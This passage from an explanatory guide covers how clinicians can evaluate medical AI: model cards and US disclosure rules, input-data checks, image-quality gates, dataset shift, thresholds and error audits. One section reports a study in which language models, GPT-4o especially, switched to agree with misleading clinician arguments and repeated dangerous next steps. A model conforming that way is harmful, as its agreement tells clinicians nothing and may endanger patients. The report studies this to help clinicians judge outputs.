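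Few clinicians can inspect a training dataset, so they usually depend on documents such as a model card, the developer's short account of what a model is for, what data it was trained on and how well it performs, ideally for each patient group. Regulators also publish summaries of some devices they have cleared, but these may not contain enough information for a review. According to Abdelqader and colleagues, an analysis of AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that most relied on retrospective studies at a single site, with limited information about the patients.

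The European Union requires developers to provide instructions for use, disclose a system's accuracy and the metrics behind it, and validate and test their data. Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues (2026) note in *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence* that developers can comply through many technical measures, some more effective than others.

In December 2024, an international group published the STANDING Together recommendations on health datasets. They say that people who compile health data should describe who is included and what the data's limitations are, and that developers should identify groups that may be at risk of harm and report how well the AI works for them. The recommendations are voluntary, but a hospital can use them as a list of questions for a vendor.

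The United States has had a more detailed requirement, which is about to end. It comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme for electronic health record software. Since January 2025, certified software has had to give users access to 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool that its developer supplies. The list in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) covers much of a bias review:

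- the criteria for including patients in the training data or excluding them
- how well the data represent different demographic groups
- how relevant the data are to the setting where clinicians will use the tool
- what the developer did to reduce bias
- the tool's validity and fairness, both in data from the original source and in data from elsewhere

Developers may mark some items as unavailable, including the results of external tests. ONC's *What New CDS Regulation Means for You* (2024) advises clinicians to treat missing information as "a signal in itself" about the tool's quality. It also encourages them to ask their managers and software developers for access, because each customer decides who can see the attributes. The software must also provide the fields for tools that a hospital builds itself or buys from another company, but the software's developer doesn't have to fill them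 in.

Even a complete set of the 31 attributes can omit important information. None directly covers how people assigned the training labels, although a description of the output could have revealed that the score in Obermeyer and colleagues' study predicted costs. Developers must also disclose whether a tool uses race as an input, but Banerjee and colleagues' work suggests that an imaging model without that input might still detect race from the image.

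In October 2026, ONC finalized a rule called HTI-5, which removes the requirement for source attributes, or "model cards", for predictive tools. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026 (US Government Accountability Office, *Department of Health and Human Services*, 2026), so the requirement still applies in early December. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that HTI-5 also ends the requirement for developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools. ONC cut 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, fewer than the 34 it had proposed, but kept its plan to drop the model cards.

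Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarizes ONC's case for removing model cards. ONC argues that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments on the cards opposed their removal. Some commenters argued that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee AI, not clinicians.

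Both sides could be right. A clinician with a few minutes per patient is unlikely to read 31 entries, but could act on a one-line warning that negative outputs are less reliable in group B. Somebody has to find that information first, and many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's device review. Developers can still provide the attributes voluntarily after December 28. If they don't, a hospital that wants them will have to require them in its purchase contract.

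## Checking the patient data behind a prediction

A model that learned from good data can still give a wrong output if it receives wrong data about the patient. A loose sensor may record a heart rhythm the patient doesn't have. If a laboratory result is late, the software may use yesterday's value or fill the gap with a typical one. A doctor may copy an old note that mentions a suspected blood clot, although a scan has since ruled it out. A blurred photograph can hide a disease. If someone opens the wrong record, every value may be accurate but belong to another patient.

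Clinicians can find these errors more easily than most other errors. Bob can look up whose name is on the X-ray and when the hospital took it, even though he can't look up whether his patient has COVID-19.

### Going through the check

Suppose an AI estimates that a woman recovering from surgery has a 6% risk of sepsis, and the hospital's threshold for an alert is 15%. Her nurse thinks she looks sicker than the estimate suggests. The first step is to find out which inputs the AI used. The nurse may have recorded the patient's confusion in the notes, but if the AI uses only vital signs and blood results, its estimate doesn't reflect that.

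The clinician then checks that each input belongs to this patient, is recent and has a believable value. Here the model used a lactate level of 1.2 mmol/L, which is normal, but the result is ten hours old. Lactate rises when tissues get too little oxygen, so the level could be higher now.

The clinician then compares the inputs with the patient's condition. The patient's hands are cold and she is breathing fast, which doesn't fit a normal lactate level, so the clinician repeats the test and gets 5.2.

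Finally, the clinician enters the correct value and checks whether the output changes. If each extra unit of lactate multiplies the odds of sepsis by 1.5 in this model, four extra units multiply them by about 5, and the estimated risk rises from 6% to 24%, well above the threshold. If the only mistake had been a temperature that was 0.1 degrees too low, correcting it might have raised the estimate only to 6.2%, and the clinician would need another explanation for the low estimate. The corrected estimate could still be wrong, but it would be based on the patient's current data.

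Some systems may not let clinicians change an input, so a clinician who finds a serious error has to decide without the output. Clinicians should also check the data behind some of the outputs they agree with, because a wrong input can still produce the answer they expected.

### How intensive care staff check data

In *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, Barry, Purdue and colleagues (2026) studied a cardiothoracic intensive care unit, which treats patients after heart and chest surgery. They spent 25 hours over three days in November 2023 observing the unit and interviewing seven nurses, four physicians and three nurse practitioners or physician assistants.

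The staff described checking data as a normal part of their work. One nurse explained that a heart monitor can signal ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, when the patient is only brushing their teeth. Another estimated that 85% of alarms were false but said staff had to check every one. Nurses often confirmed a reading before telling a physician, so that fewer false alarms reached the rest of the team.

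Participants also worried about late data. Nurses enter some readings by hand every hour and can fall behind when the unit is busy. A surgeon pointed out that staff may take vital signs only every few hours, which limits how current a prediction can be. Another participant had worked in places where sepsis alerts arrived about four hours late, when the patient might already have recovered.

One nursing coordinator doubted that an AI could recognize when "the data it's getting may not be valid". The coordinator could confirm a strange reading by looking at other things, but wasn't sure a machine could. The study didn't test this, and software can probably catch some artefacts. For example, if the heart monitor shows a lethal rhythm while the patient's blood pressure wave stays normal, a program could compare the two signals and flag the rhythm as likely false. A believable value that a nurse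 had typed into the wrong record would be harder to detect.

Barry and colleagues didn't show the staff an AI prototype, and the staff rarely used the sepsis tool they already had. So the interviews are better evidence of how the staff check monitors and records than of how they would check an AI's outputs. The study didn't measure how often their checks were right.

Checking a risk score is harder than checking an alarm, because the score may combine dozens of readings. Barry and colleagues suggest that software should warn staff when data are missing or older than a set limit, and should list on request the inputs that most influenced a prediction. A nurse can use this list to decide which readings to check first, though it may not show whether the output is right. This is a more modest use of explanations than the one Amann and colleagues had in mind.

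*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) describes SepsisLab, a prototype that plots a patient's past and predicted sepsis risk with a shaded band for uncertainty. It also ranks laboratory tests by how much each would reduce that uncertainty, so a clinician can order the most informative one.

### Image-quality gates

Software can also check an image before analysing it and reject one that is too poor. An early field study showed that this can cause problems. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that were using a Google AI to look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness.

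*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Google's system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This frustrated the nurses, especially when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye. They sometimes wasted time trying to retake or edit the image.

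The image-quality gate may still have classified many of these images correctly. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* covers earlier images from Thailand's screening programme. Experts reviewed a sample of images where the algorithm and a human grader disagreed about whether the image was good enough to grade, and they agreed with the algorithm 70.9% of the time. But *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2025 review, describes a study in which the AI classified 36% of images as ungradable, compared with 16% for the ophthalmologist.

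Better photographs reduce the problem. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology*, another 2025 review, immediate feedback to staff lowered the share of ungradable images in a larger Thai study. In *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy*, staff used one type of camera under the same lighting throughout, and only 4 of 1,996 images were ungradable, all because of cataracts.

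An image-quality check that passes everything is less annoying than a strict one but can be more dangerous. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, tested an AI called RetinaLyze in ten Danish general practices in 2022 and 2023. Staff photographed the eyes of 183 patients with diabetes and judged the quality of each image before running the software. The software can also report that an image is too poor, but it never did, although two specialists later classed 68 of the images (18.6%) as ungradable.

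Krogh and colleagues give results with and without the ungradable images, so we can work out how the AI did on gradable and ungradable images separately. The ground truth came from ophthalmologists, who graded new photographs taken at an eye clinic about six weeks later on average.

| | Gradable images | Ungradable images |
|---|---|---|
| Images analysed | 274 | 62 |
| Eyes with retinopathy | 15 | 4 |
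| Retinopathy the AI detected | 12 | 2 |
| Negative outputs that were wrong | 3 of 233 (1.3%) | 2 of 58 (3.4%) |

The AI called 58 of the 62 ungradable images healthy. Nearly all of those eyes were healthy, because retinopathy was rare in this group, but the images contained little evidence of that. Only four of the ungradable images came from diseased eyes, so the difference in error rates could easily be due to chance. Image quality is also partly a matter of opinion. The specialists' rate of agreement implies that they disagreed about roughly 40 of the 68 images, which Krogh and colleagues then counted as ungradable.

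A clinician therefore needs to know what a system does with a poor image. The system in *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* prompts the user to retake a poor photograph but grades every image anyway, so a grade from it doesn't show that the image was good enough.

### Warnings about unfamiliar cases

A sharp image can still show something that was not in the model's training data, and models often give confident outputs in such cases. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026) surveys models that classify an image by comparing it with stored examples called prototypes. If a patient has a rare disease or the hospital uses a different scanner, the image may resemble none of the prototypes, and the model may match it to an unrelated one. Only four of the survey's 101 core studies explicitly detected or rejected unknown inputs.

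The out-of-distribution alerts that Cabitza and Parimbelli recommend are meant for these cases. They should easily catch an input like a chest X-ray sent to software for eye photographs, a mix-up that *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) mentions. An unfamiliar lung disease on an otherwise ordinary chest X-ray is probably much harder to catch.

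Hospitals can't assume that a detector works on medical images just because it works on everyday photographs. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested detection methods on 14 medical datasets and found that results from everyday images didn't carry over to them.

Some detectors also can't assess every scan. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) presents a detector for an AI that outlines lung tumours on scans. The detector works only if the AI has outlined something, so it can't warn a clinician about an unfamiliar scan on which the AI marked nothing. Its developers recommend it as one part of a screening process and say no such method is perfect.

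Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar data would miss many input errors, because a ten-hour-old lactate result or another patient's chest X-ray would not look unfamiliar. The absence of a warning means at most that the data resemble what the model learned from, so someone still has to check that the data are current and belong to the right patient.

### Signs of dataset shift

Dataset shift affects many patients at once. It happens when changes in patients, equipment or practice make current data differ from the data the model learned from. The outputs can get worse even when every input is accurate. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that learned to predict deaths from COVID-19 before vaccines were available, and would greatly overestimate the risk for vaccinated patients.

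Mayo Clinic Platform's *Shift Happens* summarizes work by Samuel Finlayson and colleagues, who described 14 ways this can happen and grouped them into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. For example, a hospital may buy a new model of X-ray scanner or switch to a new system of diagnostic codes. When COVID-19 changed who was in hospital, a widely used sepsis alert stopped working well. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* reports that the alert had to be switched off.

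A similar mismatch can exist from the first day a tool is used in a new setting. The intensive care staff in Barry and colleagues' study thought their hospital's general sepsis tool did badly on their unit because many patients there had cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood and which can look very much like sepsis. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, cites a study of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% were less accurate on data from elsewhere.

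Clinicians can notice some of these changes before anyone has measured a decline. They know when a new scanner arrives, the laboratory changes a test or the ward starts taking a different kind of patient. They may also notice that the AI is flagging far more people than last month, or that it keeps making mistakes on data from the same machine.

One odd output is weak evidence of a shift. Suppose an average of 2 in every 20 flags are normally wrong. Chance alone would produce 4 or more wrong flags in a set of 20 about 13% of the time, so 4 wrong flags might just be due to chance. Chance would produce 7 or more only about 0.2% of the time, so a clinician who saw that many would have good reason to report it. The count is useful only if the clinician knows the normal error rate and learns which flags were wrong. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*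 (2026), clinicians are seldom required to learn how to evaluate a model's performance.

### When the clinician's opinion is part of the input

Doctors who ask a language model about a patient often include a suspected diagnosis in the question, and this can change the answer as much as a wrong blood result could.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 versions of eight language models. Each version analysed a case alone, then with an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and then with a misleading list. To make the misleading lists, the researchers removed the correct diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might suggest. They ran every case 20 times in each condition and told the models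 to analyse it independently, without copying the clinician.

With the expert's list, the models included the correct diagnosis in their own lists 20.4 percentage points more often on average. All 21 versions improved, though some of the gain must have come from copying, because the correct answer was in the input. With the misleading list, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 14 versions. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

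The models also repeated dangerous advice. Clinicians rated how much harm each misleading next step could do. On average, a model repeated 41% of the steps that could cause severe harm and 32% of those that could cause death in at least one of its 20 runs. Those figures fell to 10% and 5% for steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Running a case many times and keeping only the steps that appear in more than half of the runs would therefore remove most of the harmful ones. It would also lose some good advice, since this rule kept 73% of the expert's helpful steps.

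In another experiment, each model chose a single diagnosis and then received an argument against it. The argument favoured the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong, and a plausible wrong one if the model was right. We can use these results to calculate how strongly a model's switch to the clinician's diagnosis supports that diagnosis. For the last column of the table, we assume that the clinician and the model disagree and that one of them is right, with each equally likely.

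| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong | Chance that the clinician is right if the model switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 51% |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 94% | 75% | 56% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26% to 28% | 6% to 7% | about 80% |

GPT-4o changed its answer to agree with the argument almost every time, so a clinician can learn practically nothing from its agreement. GPT-5 with reasoning rarely accepted a wrong argument, which makes its agreement more informative, but it also rejected the correct argument nearly three-quarters of the time. Newer models may handle disagreement better. The arguments in the study were short and polished, and a real doctor's messages may have a different effect.

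The copying is hard to notice because the model presents the clinician's ideas as part of its own analysis. A doctor who types "I think this is lupus" and receives a list with lupus at the top can't tell whether the model would have ranked it first anyway. As with a colleague's second opinion, agreement is better evidence if the model answers before the doctor shares a diagnosis. Lopez and colleagues recommend this order for models that tend to conform.

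Doctors who do share their opinion can say that they are unsure of it. When the researchers added such a statement, all three models they tried it on regained the accuracy they had lost because of the misleading lists. But neither this nor the other prompts they tested reliably stopped GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous next steps.

Asking the AI first doesn't ensure an independent opinion if it can already read the patient's record. Yesterday's note may contain another doctor's working diagnosis, perhaps copied from the day before. If the AI suggests the same diagnosis, the clinician needs to find out what evidence the first doctor had for it.

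## Performance trade-offs and error analysis

An AI that receives the right data about the right patient still makes mistakes. Its threshold affects whether these are mostly missed cases or mostly false alarms. Error analysis is the search for the kinds of case in which the mistakes occur. Ferrario and Loi list this trade-off and error analysis among the things a physician can examine without an explanation. Both can show when an output deserves less confidence than usual.

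### What a flag is worth

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the AI flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged. With a lower threshold, the AI flags more people, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. A clinician looking at a flagged patient needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are ill, which depends on both the AI and how common the disease is.

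The table shows the expected results for 10,000 patients at two thresholds, in a screening programme where 1% of people are ill and in a specialist clinic where 20% are.

| | Screening, lower threshold | Screening, higher threshold | Clinic, lower threshold | Clinic, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% | 90% | 97% |
| Ill patients flagged | 90 | 80 | 1,800 | 1,600 |
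| Ill patients missed | 10 | 20 | 200 | 400 |
| False alarms | 990 | 297 | 800 | 240 |
| Positive predictive value | 8.3% | 21% | 69% | 87% |
| Risk of disease after a negative output | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 4.9% |

In the screening programme, 11 of every 12 flags at the lower threshold are false alarms. In the clinic, more than two-thirds of the same AI's flags at that threshold are correct. A doctor who got used to the AI in the clinic and then moved to screening could easily trust its flags far too much.

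Clinicians can work out what a flag means for their own patients by using odds:

odds of disease after a flag = odds before it × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

At the lower threshold, a flag multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9. A 1% risk is odds of 1:99, which become 9:99, or a risk of 8.3%. If a patient's symptoms already put the risk at 5%, the odds rise from 1:19 to 9:19, or a risk of 32%. This assumes that the AI's sensitivity and specificity are the same for patients with those symptoms.

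The best threshold also depends on the setting. In the screening programme, the lower threshold finds 10 more ill patients but raises 693 more false alarms, or about 69 for each extra patient found. In the clinic, it finds 200 more and raises 560 more false alarms, fewer than 3 for each. If missing one patient did as much harm as 20 false alarms, the higher threshold would be better for screening and the lower one for the clinic. Overall accuracy is a poor way to choose a threshold, because an AI that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99% of the people in the screening programme.

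Clinicians usually can't change the threshold, but they can find out which kind of error it makes more common. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, an AI and four radiologists each looked for 16 kinds of abnormality on 229 CT scans. The AI raised 262 false alarms and missed 161 findings. The radiologists each raised 5 to 27 false alarms but missed 470 to 562 findings, some of which they may have thought too minor to mention. A radiologist using this AI would have good reason to look again wherever it flagged something they hadn't reported, but not to accept the flag without looking.

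### When a threshold fails in another hospital

A threshold that works well in one hospital can fail in another, even if the AI is still good at telling ill patients from healthy ones. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tested an AI that detects hip fractures, trained on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. On 400 other X-rays from that hospital, the AI scored 0.994 for ranking fractures above healthy hips, where 1 is perfect, and five radiologists scored 0.969. On 81 X-rays from Stanford in California, the AI scored 0.980, which was not significantly lower.

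| | Adelaide, original threshold | Stanford, original threshold | Stanford, much lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.5% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Specificity | 99.5% | 100% | 87.8% |

At Stanford the AI still gave nearly all the fractures higher scores than the healthy hips, but a quarter of the fractures scored below the threshold. About 14% of the hip X-rays from Adelaide's emergency department showed a fracture. If the share were the same at Stanford, 3.9% of the X-rays with a negative output there would show a fracture, compared with 0.7% in Adelaide.

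The researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 to restore sensitivity. If 14% of X-rays showed a fracture, about 57% of those flagged at Stanford would then have one, compared with 97% in Adelaide at the original threshold. These estimates are rough, because the Stanford test included only 40 fractures and the researchers chose the lower threshold using the same X-rays.

A local test can also mislead if it leaves out cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* describes two checks of an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The AI's sensitivity was 84.6% in the first check and 90.9% in the second, but these figures exclude scans the software didn't process (13 of 59 in the first check and 6 of 46 in the second). If clots were equally common on the unprocessed scans, the AI caught only about 66% and 79% of patients with clots. A radiologist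 who sees no alert therefore needs to know whether the AI analysed the scan.

### Going through an error analysis

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often an AI is wrong, but not in which cases. To identify those cases, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a method from *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022). Liu and colleagues distinguish an error, which may happen only once, from a failure mode, which recurs under certain conditions. They also count a correct output as an error if the model clearly reached it for a bad reason, such as relying on the ink a surgeon had drawn around a mole, because such a model is likely to fail on other patients.

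Before looking at any outputs, the auditors write down what the system is for and list the ways it could fail. They rank these failures by how severe the harm would be, how often they would happen and how likely staff are to notice in time. The hip-fracture audit scored severity and frequency from 1 to 4, where a 4 meant possible injury or death for severity and several failures a day for frequency. Liu and colleagues advise using the ranking to decide what to investigate first, not as a measure of safety.

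The auditors then collect the wrong outputs and find the correct answer for each. On the 400 Adelaide X-rays, half of which showed a fracture, the AI missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm. The researchers identified these errors from X-ray reports, later scans and surgical records covering at least six months. A hospital that audits a system already in use has a harder job, since it may learn only of the errors that somebody noticed.

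The next step is to sort the errors by type and harm. An AI that misses a finding may still flag the patient's X-ray as abnormal. In *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*, the AI missed 38 opacities, pale areas that can be a sign of pneumonia, but still marked 25 of those X-rays as abnormal. The other 13 misses were probably more dangerous, because nothing in the output would have prompted a radiologist to look again.

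Finding clusters requires someone to look for what the errors have in common. The radiologist who reviewed the hip-fracture errors noticed that several involved unusual-looking bones. To calculate the AI's error rate on such bones, the researchers also needed to know how many it had read correctly, so they relabelled the test X-rays. They found six cases of Paget's disease, which distorts bone, or severe deformity of the top of the thigh bone. The AI was wrong on three of the six (50%), compared with 2.5% overall.

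The cluster suggests that the AI may fail on abnormal bones. Another hypothesis came from a single surprising error, in which the AI missed a fracture even though the broken ends had moved far apart. Heatmaps suggested that the AI relied on a smooth curve along the inner side of the hip, and in this X-ray the broken pieces happened to form a similar curve. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concluded little from one case. Still, heatmaps may be better suited to generating hypotheses like this one than to judging one patient's output, because auditors can then test the hypothesis.

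The auditors need new cases to test a suspected failure mode. Anyone who compares ten errors on enough features will find something that several of them share, so the errors that suggested a hypothesis can't also confirm it. Suppose the auditors collected 20 new X-rays of abnormal bones. At the AI's usual error rate of 2.5%, the chance of four or more errors would be about 0.1%, so that many would be strong evidence of a failure mode. But only 6 of the original 400 X-rays showed such bones, so the auditors would have to search through about 1,300 to find 20.

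If the new cases confirm the failure mode, the hospital can require an extra human check for the affected patients, stop using the AI for them or withdraw the system, as Liu and colleagues suggest. If the AI improves care for everyone else, though, the excluded patients get worse care than the rest. A hospital can also agree in advance on a minimum performance below which it will switch the system off.

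### Subgroups that nobody recorded

Auditors can compare error rates by age or sex because hospitals record both, and researchers find most known demographic bias this way. But auditors can't compare error rates by a feature that isn't in the records. Liu and colleagues give the example of an AI that detects pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall. Its overall score was 0.87, but it had partly learned to detect chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. It scored 0.94 on X-rays that showed a drain and only 0.77 on those that didn't.

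Patients without chest drains need the AI most because nobody has treated their pneumothorax yet. If 80 of 100 patients with a pneumothorax in a test set had drains, and the AI detected 95% of those cases but only 50% of the others, its overall sensitivity would be 86%. In an emergency department where no one had a drain yet, it would miss half the cases.

Auditors can find such groups by asking specialists, before the test, which variants of a disease might matter, and then labelling the images by variant. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this with the position and severity of fractures. Labelling takes time, so auditors can start with the groups in which an error would do the most harm.

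Software can look for groups that no one thought to check, but it also misses some. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that subtle differences in how a machine acquired an image can make a model less accurate without triggering an alert for unusual data. Some methods group images by the model's internal representation of them and look for groups with many errors. These methods can't find a group when the representation leaves out the irregularities that cause the errors, as it often does.

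### Audits of language models

A language model can correctly detect a problem but misidentify its cause and recommend the wrong treatment. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) audited a model that reviewed the records of 277 patients in north-west England for unsafe prescriptions. An experienced clinician judged that 206 of the patients had a problem. The model flagged all 206 and correctly left 59 of the other 71 unflagged, but its output was fully correct, including the proposed change, for only 130 of the 277.

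The researchers sorted 178 failures by cause.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too much confidence when information was missing | 51 | Advising a patient to stop methotrexate without consulting the specialist who managed it |
| Applying a guideline without considering the patient | 49 | Restarting every heart medicine that a frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months earlier |
| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Treating two strengths of ramipril as a duplicate, when the patient needed both to make up the dose |
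| Factual errors | 25 | Mistaking a heart medicine for an opioid |
| Right goal but unsafe steps | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of gradually |

Sorting the failures shows which remedies are worth trying. Giving the model a drug database to consult might prevent many of the factual errors, but these were only 14% of the failures. Some of the others may have occurred because the records contained only coded entries, with no written notes on matters such as a dying patient's wishes. The clinician thought that about 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or mild harm if someone had followed the advice, and that one could have caused severe harm. The model, gpt-oss-120b, dates from August 2025, so newer models may fail less often or in other ways.

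Errors of omission may be the hardest for a clinician to notice, because checking each recommendation in the output doesn't reveal one that is missing. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested language models on requests for specialist advice. Depending on the model, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, and most of these errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed.

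Language models that write radiology reports can make errors that are easy to describe but could be dangerous. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, an August 2026 paper, includes a radiologist's audit of 100 AI-written chest X-ray reports. Some reports put a finding on the wrong side of the body or turned a negative statement into a positive one, or the reverse. Because only one radiologist did the audit, the paper treats these error categories as hypotheses.

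Some of the mistakes AI models make resemble those of doctors. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) found errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations of models' reasoning. The most common were ending the search for information too early, settling on a diagnosis too soon and sticking with a first impression. The error rate ranged from 1.7% to 26.7% across models, so a failure pattern found in one model may be rare in another.

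Other errors recur across models. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), more than half of the 34 models made a high-risk error on each of the 15 most dangerous questions. All 34 got the same question wrong, so a doctor who compared several of these models' answers to it would not have found a correct one.

Sorting errors by hand is slow, so some researchers have used language models to do it. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, a model sorted 253 wrong answers to Spanish exams for entry to specialist training in medicine and other health professions. It attributed 39% to gaps in knowledge, far more than the share of factual errors in Normand and colleagues' audit. The comparison is weak because exam questions are very different from real prescriptions and the sorting itself was doubtful. A second model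 often assigned a different cause, with an agreement score of 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and no clinician checked the labels. *MedError* describes a tool that combines a language model's sorting with human review. Corrections based on it made software that extracts facts from clinical notes only slightly more accurate.

### When the ground truth is wrong

An audit depends on correctly judging which outputs were wrong, and an AI can influence those judgments too. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), a language model answered 1,664 questions about patient records, and an automatic grader marked 78 answers as wrong. A cancer specialist reviewed the 78, judged 15 of them correct and found only trivial errors in another 15. Without this review, more than a third of the "errors" in the analysis would have been false or trivial.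 The review covered only answers that the grader had rejected, so it couldn't show how many wrong answers the grader had accepted.

A human reviewer who sees the AI's output first may also agree with it too readily, as the clinician in Normand and colleagues' audit may have done. The clinician's verdicts on whether a patient had a problem matched the model's original outputs for 95.7% of patients. When the researchers reran the model on the same patients, its answers sometimes changed, and they calculated that this inconsistency alone should have limited agreement to about 88%. The higher figure suggests that the original outputs influenced the verdicts. If so, the audit probably missed some errors.

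In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) show how much can depend on the choice of ground truth. They asked 51 Hungarian secondary-school students to decide whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Each student judged the X-rays once with an AI's help and once without, four weeks apart. The X-rays came from a public collection, and the AI had learned from other labelled X-rays in it. The researchers scored the students' answers against the collection's labels, then against the verdicts of a panel of one radiologist and two trainees who hadn't seen the labels or the AI's outputs.

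| Ground truth | X-rays scored | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection's labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% |
| Panel's verdicts | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% |

The students' improvement was statistically significant when measured against the collection's labels but not, in the main analysis, when measured against the panel's verdicts. The panel had judged 23 of the X-rays too uncertain to call, and most of the apparent benefit came from these. Seeing the AI's output led students to change 116 of their answers on these X-rays to match the collection's labels and only 26 to contradict them. The students may have learned how borderline knees were labelled in the collection without getting better at recognizing the disease.

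The choice also changed what counted as over-reliance. The AI detected osteoarthritis on three X-rays that were labelled healthy in the collection but diseased by the panel. Students agreed with the AI on these X-rays 101 times, which was over-reliance under the collection's labels but appropriate reliance under the panel's.

Baltay and colleagues don't claim that the panel was right. Its members' agreement score was only 0.18 on the full five-grade scale, and they may have used stricter standards than whoever labelled the collection. The students weren't clinicians, and the researchers chose the X-rays so that the AI would be wrong on 30% of them by the collection's labels. But the same problem could affect a hospital that has staff label images with an AI's help and then uses those labels to audit the AI. Some of the AI's errors would end up in those labels, and the audit would count them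 as correct.

### Errors that clinicians share

An audit of the AI alone doesn't show which of its errors a clinician would catch. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals have clinicians and the AI assess the same cases separately before adopting the system. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the AI is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. If the clinician's and the AI's errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong in about 7 cases.

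A clinician has a good chance of catching the 60 errors that only the AI makes. The 15 errors that both make are harder to catch, because there may be no disagreement to reveal them. If these shared errors were mostly of one kind, such as missed small fractures in elderly patients, the hospital could order another scan for those patients even when the clinician and the AI agree.

Checking whether an AI's errors are independent of clinicians' errors is difficult because it takes so many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting an AI if it shares more than 1.2 times as many errors with clinicians as expected by chance. With the error rates in their example, an AI whose errors were independent would pass an audit of 1,000 cases only 3% of the time, and one of 20,000 cases 60% of the time. A single hospital would rarely have enough confirmed diagnoses for an audit that large. Amoei and colleagues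 know of no published audit of this kind at a hospital planning to use the AI.

### How the findings reach the bedside

Few clinicians are likely to carry out an error analysis themselves. Chouvarda, Colantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Differences in technical and clinical perspectives on AI validation in cancer imaging*, surveyed 49 people working on five European research projects. Of the 19 in the clinical group, about 80% said they didn't know how to analyse a model's errors, while 84% named explainability as a reason to consider a model trustworthy. The sample was small, but these clinicians had chosen to work on AI research, so the share who can't analyse errors might well be higher among other clinicians.

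The 30 technical respondents knew more, but only about 63% always did some form of error analysis, and 53% investigated why a model made mistakes only if they had time. Most were building research prototypes rather than systems for immediate clinical use, which may partly explain this.

Clinicians can use the results without knowing the method. Known failure patterns, which are short descriptions of when the AI tends to be wrong, help them. The table gives some examples and a check based on each one.

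| Known failure pattern | Possible check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hip-fracture AI, bones deformed by disease | Disregard the output and consider another scan | 3 errors in 6 cases |
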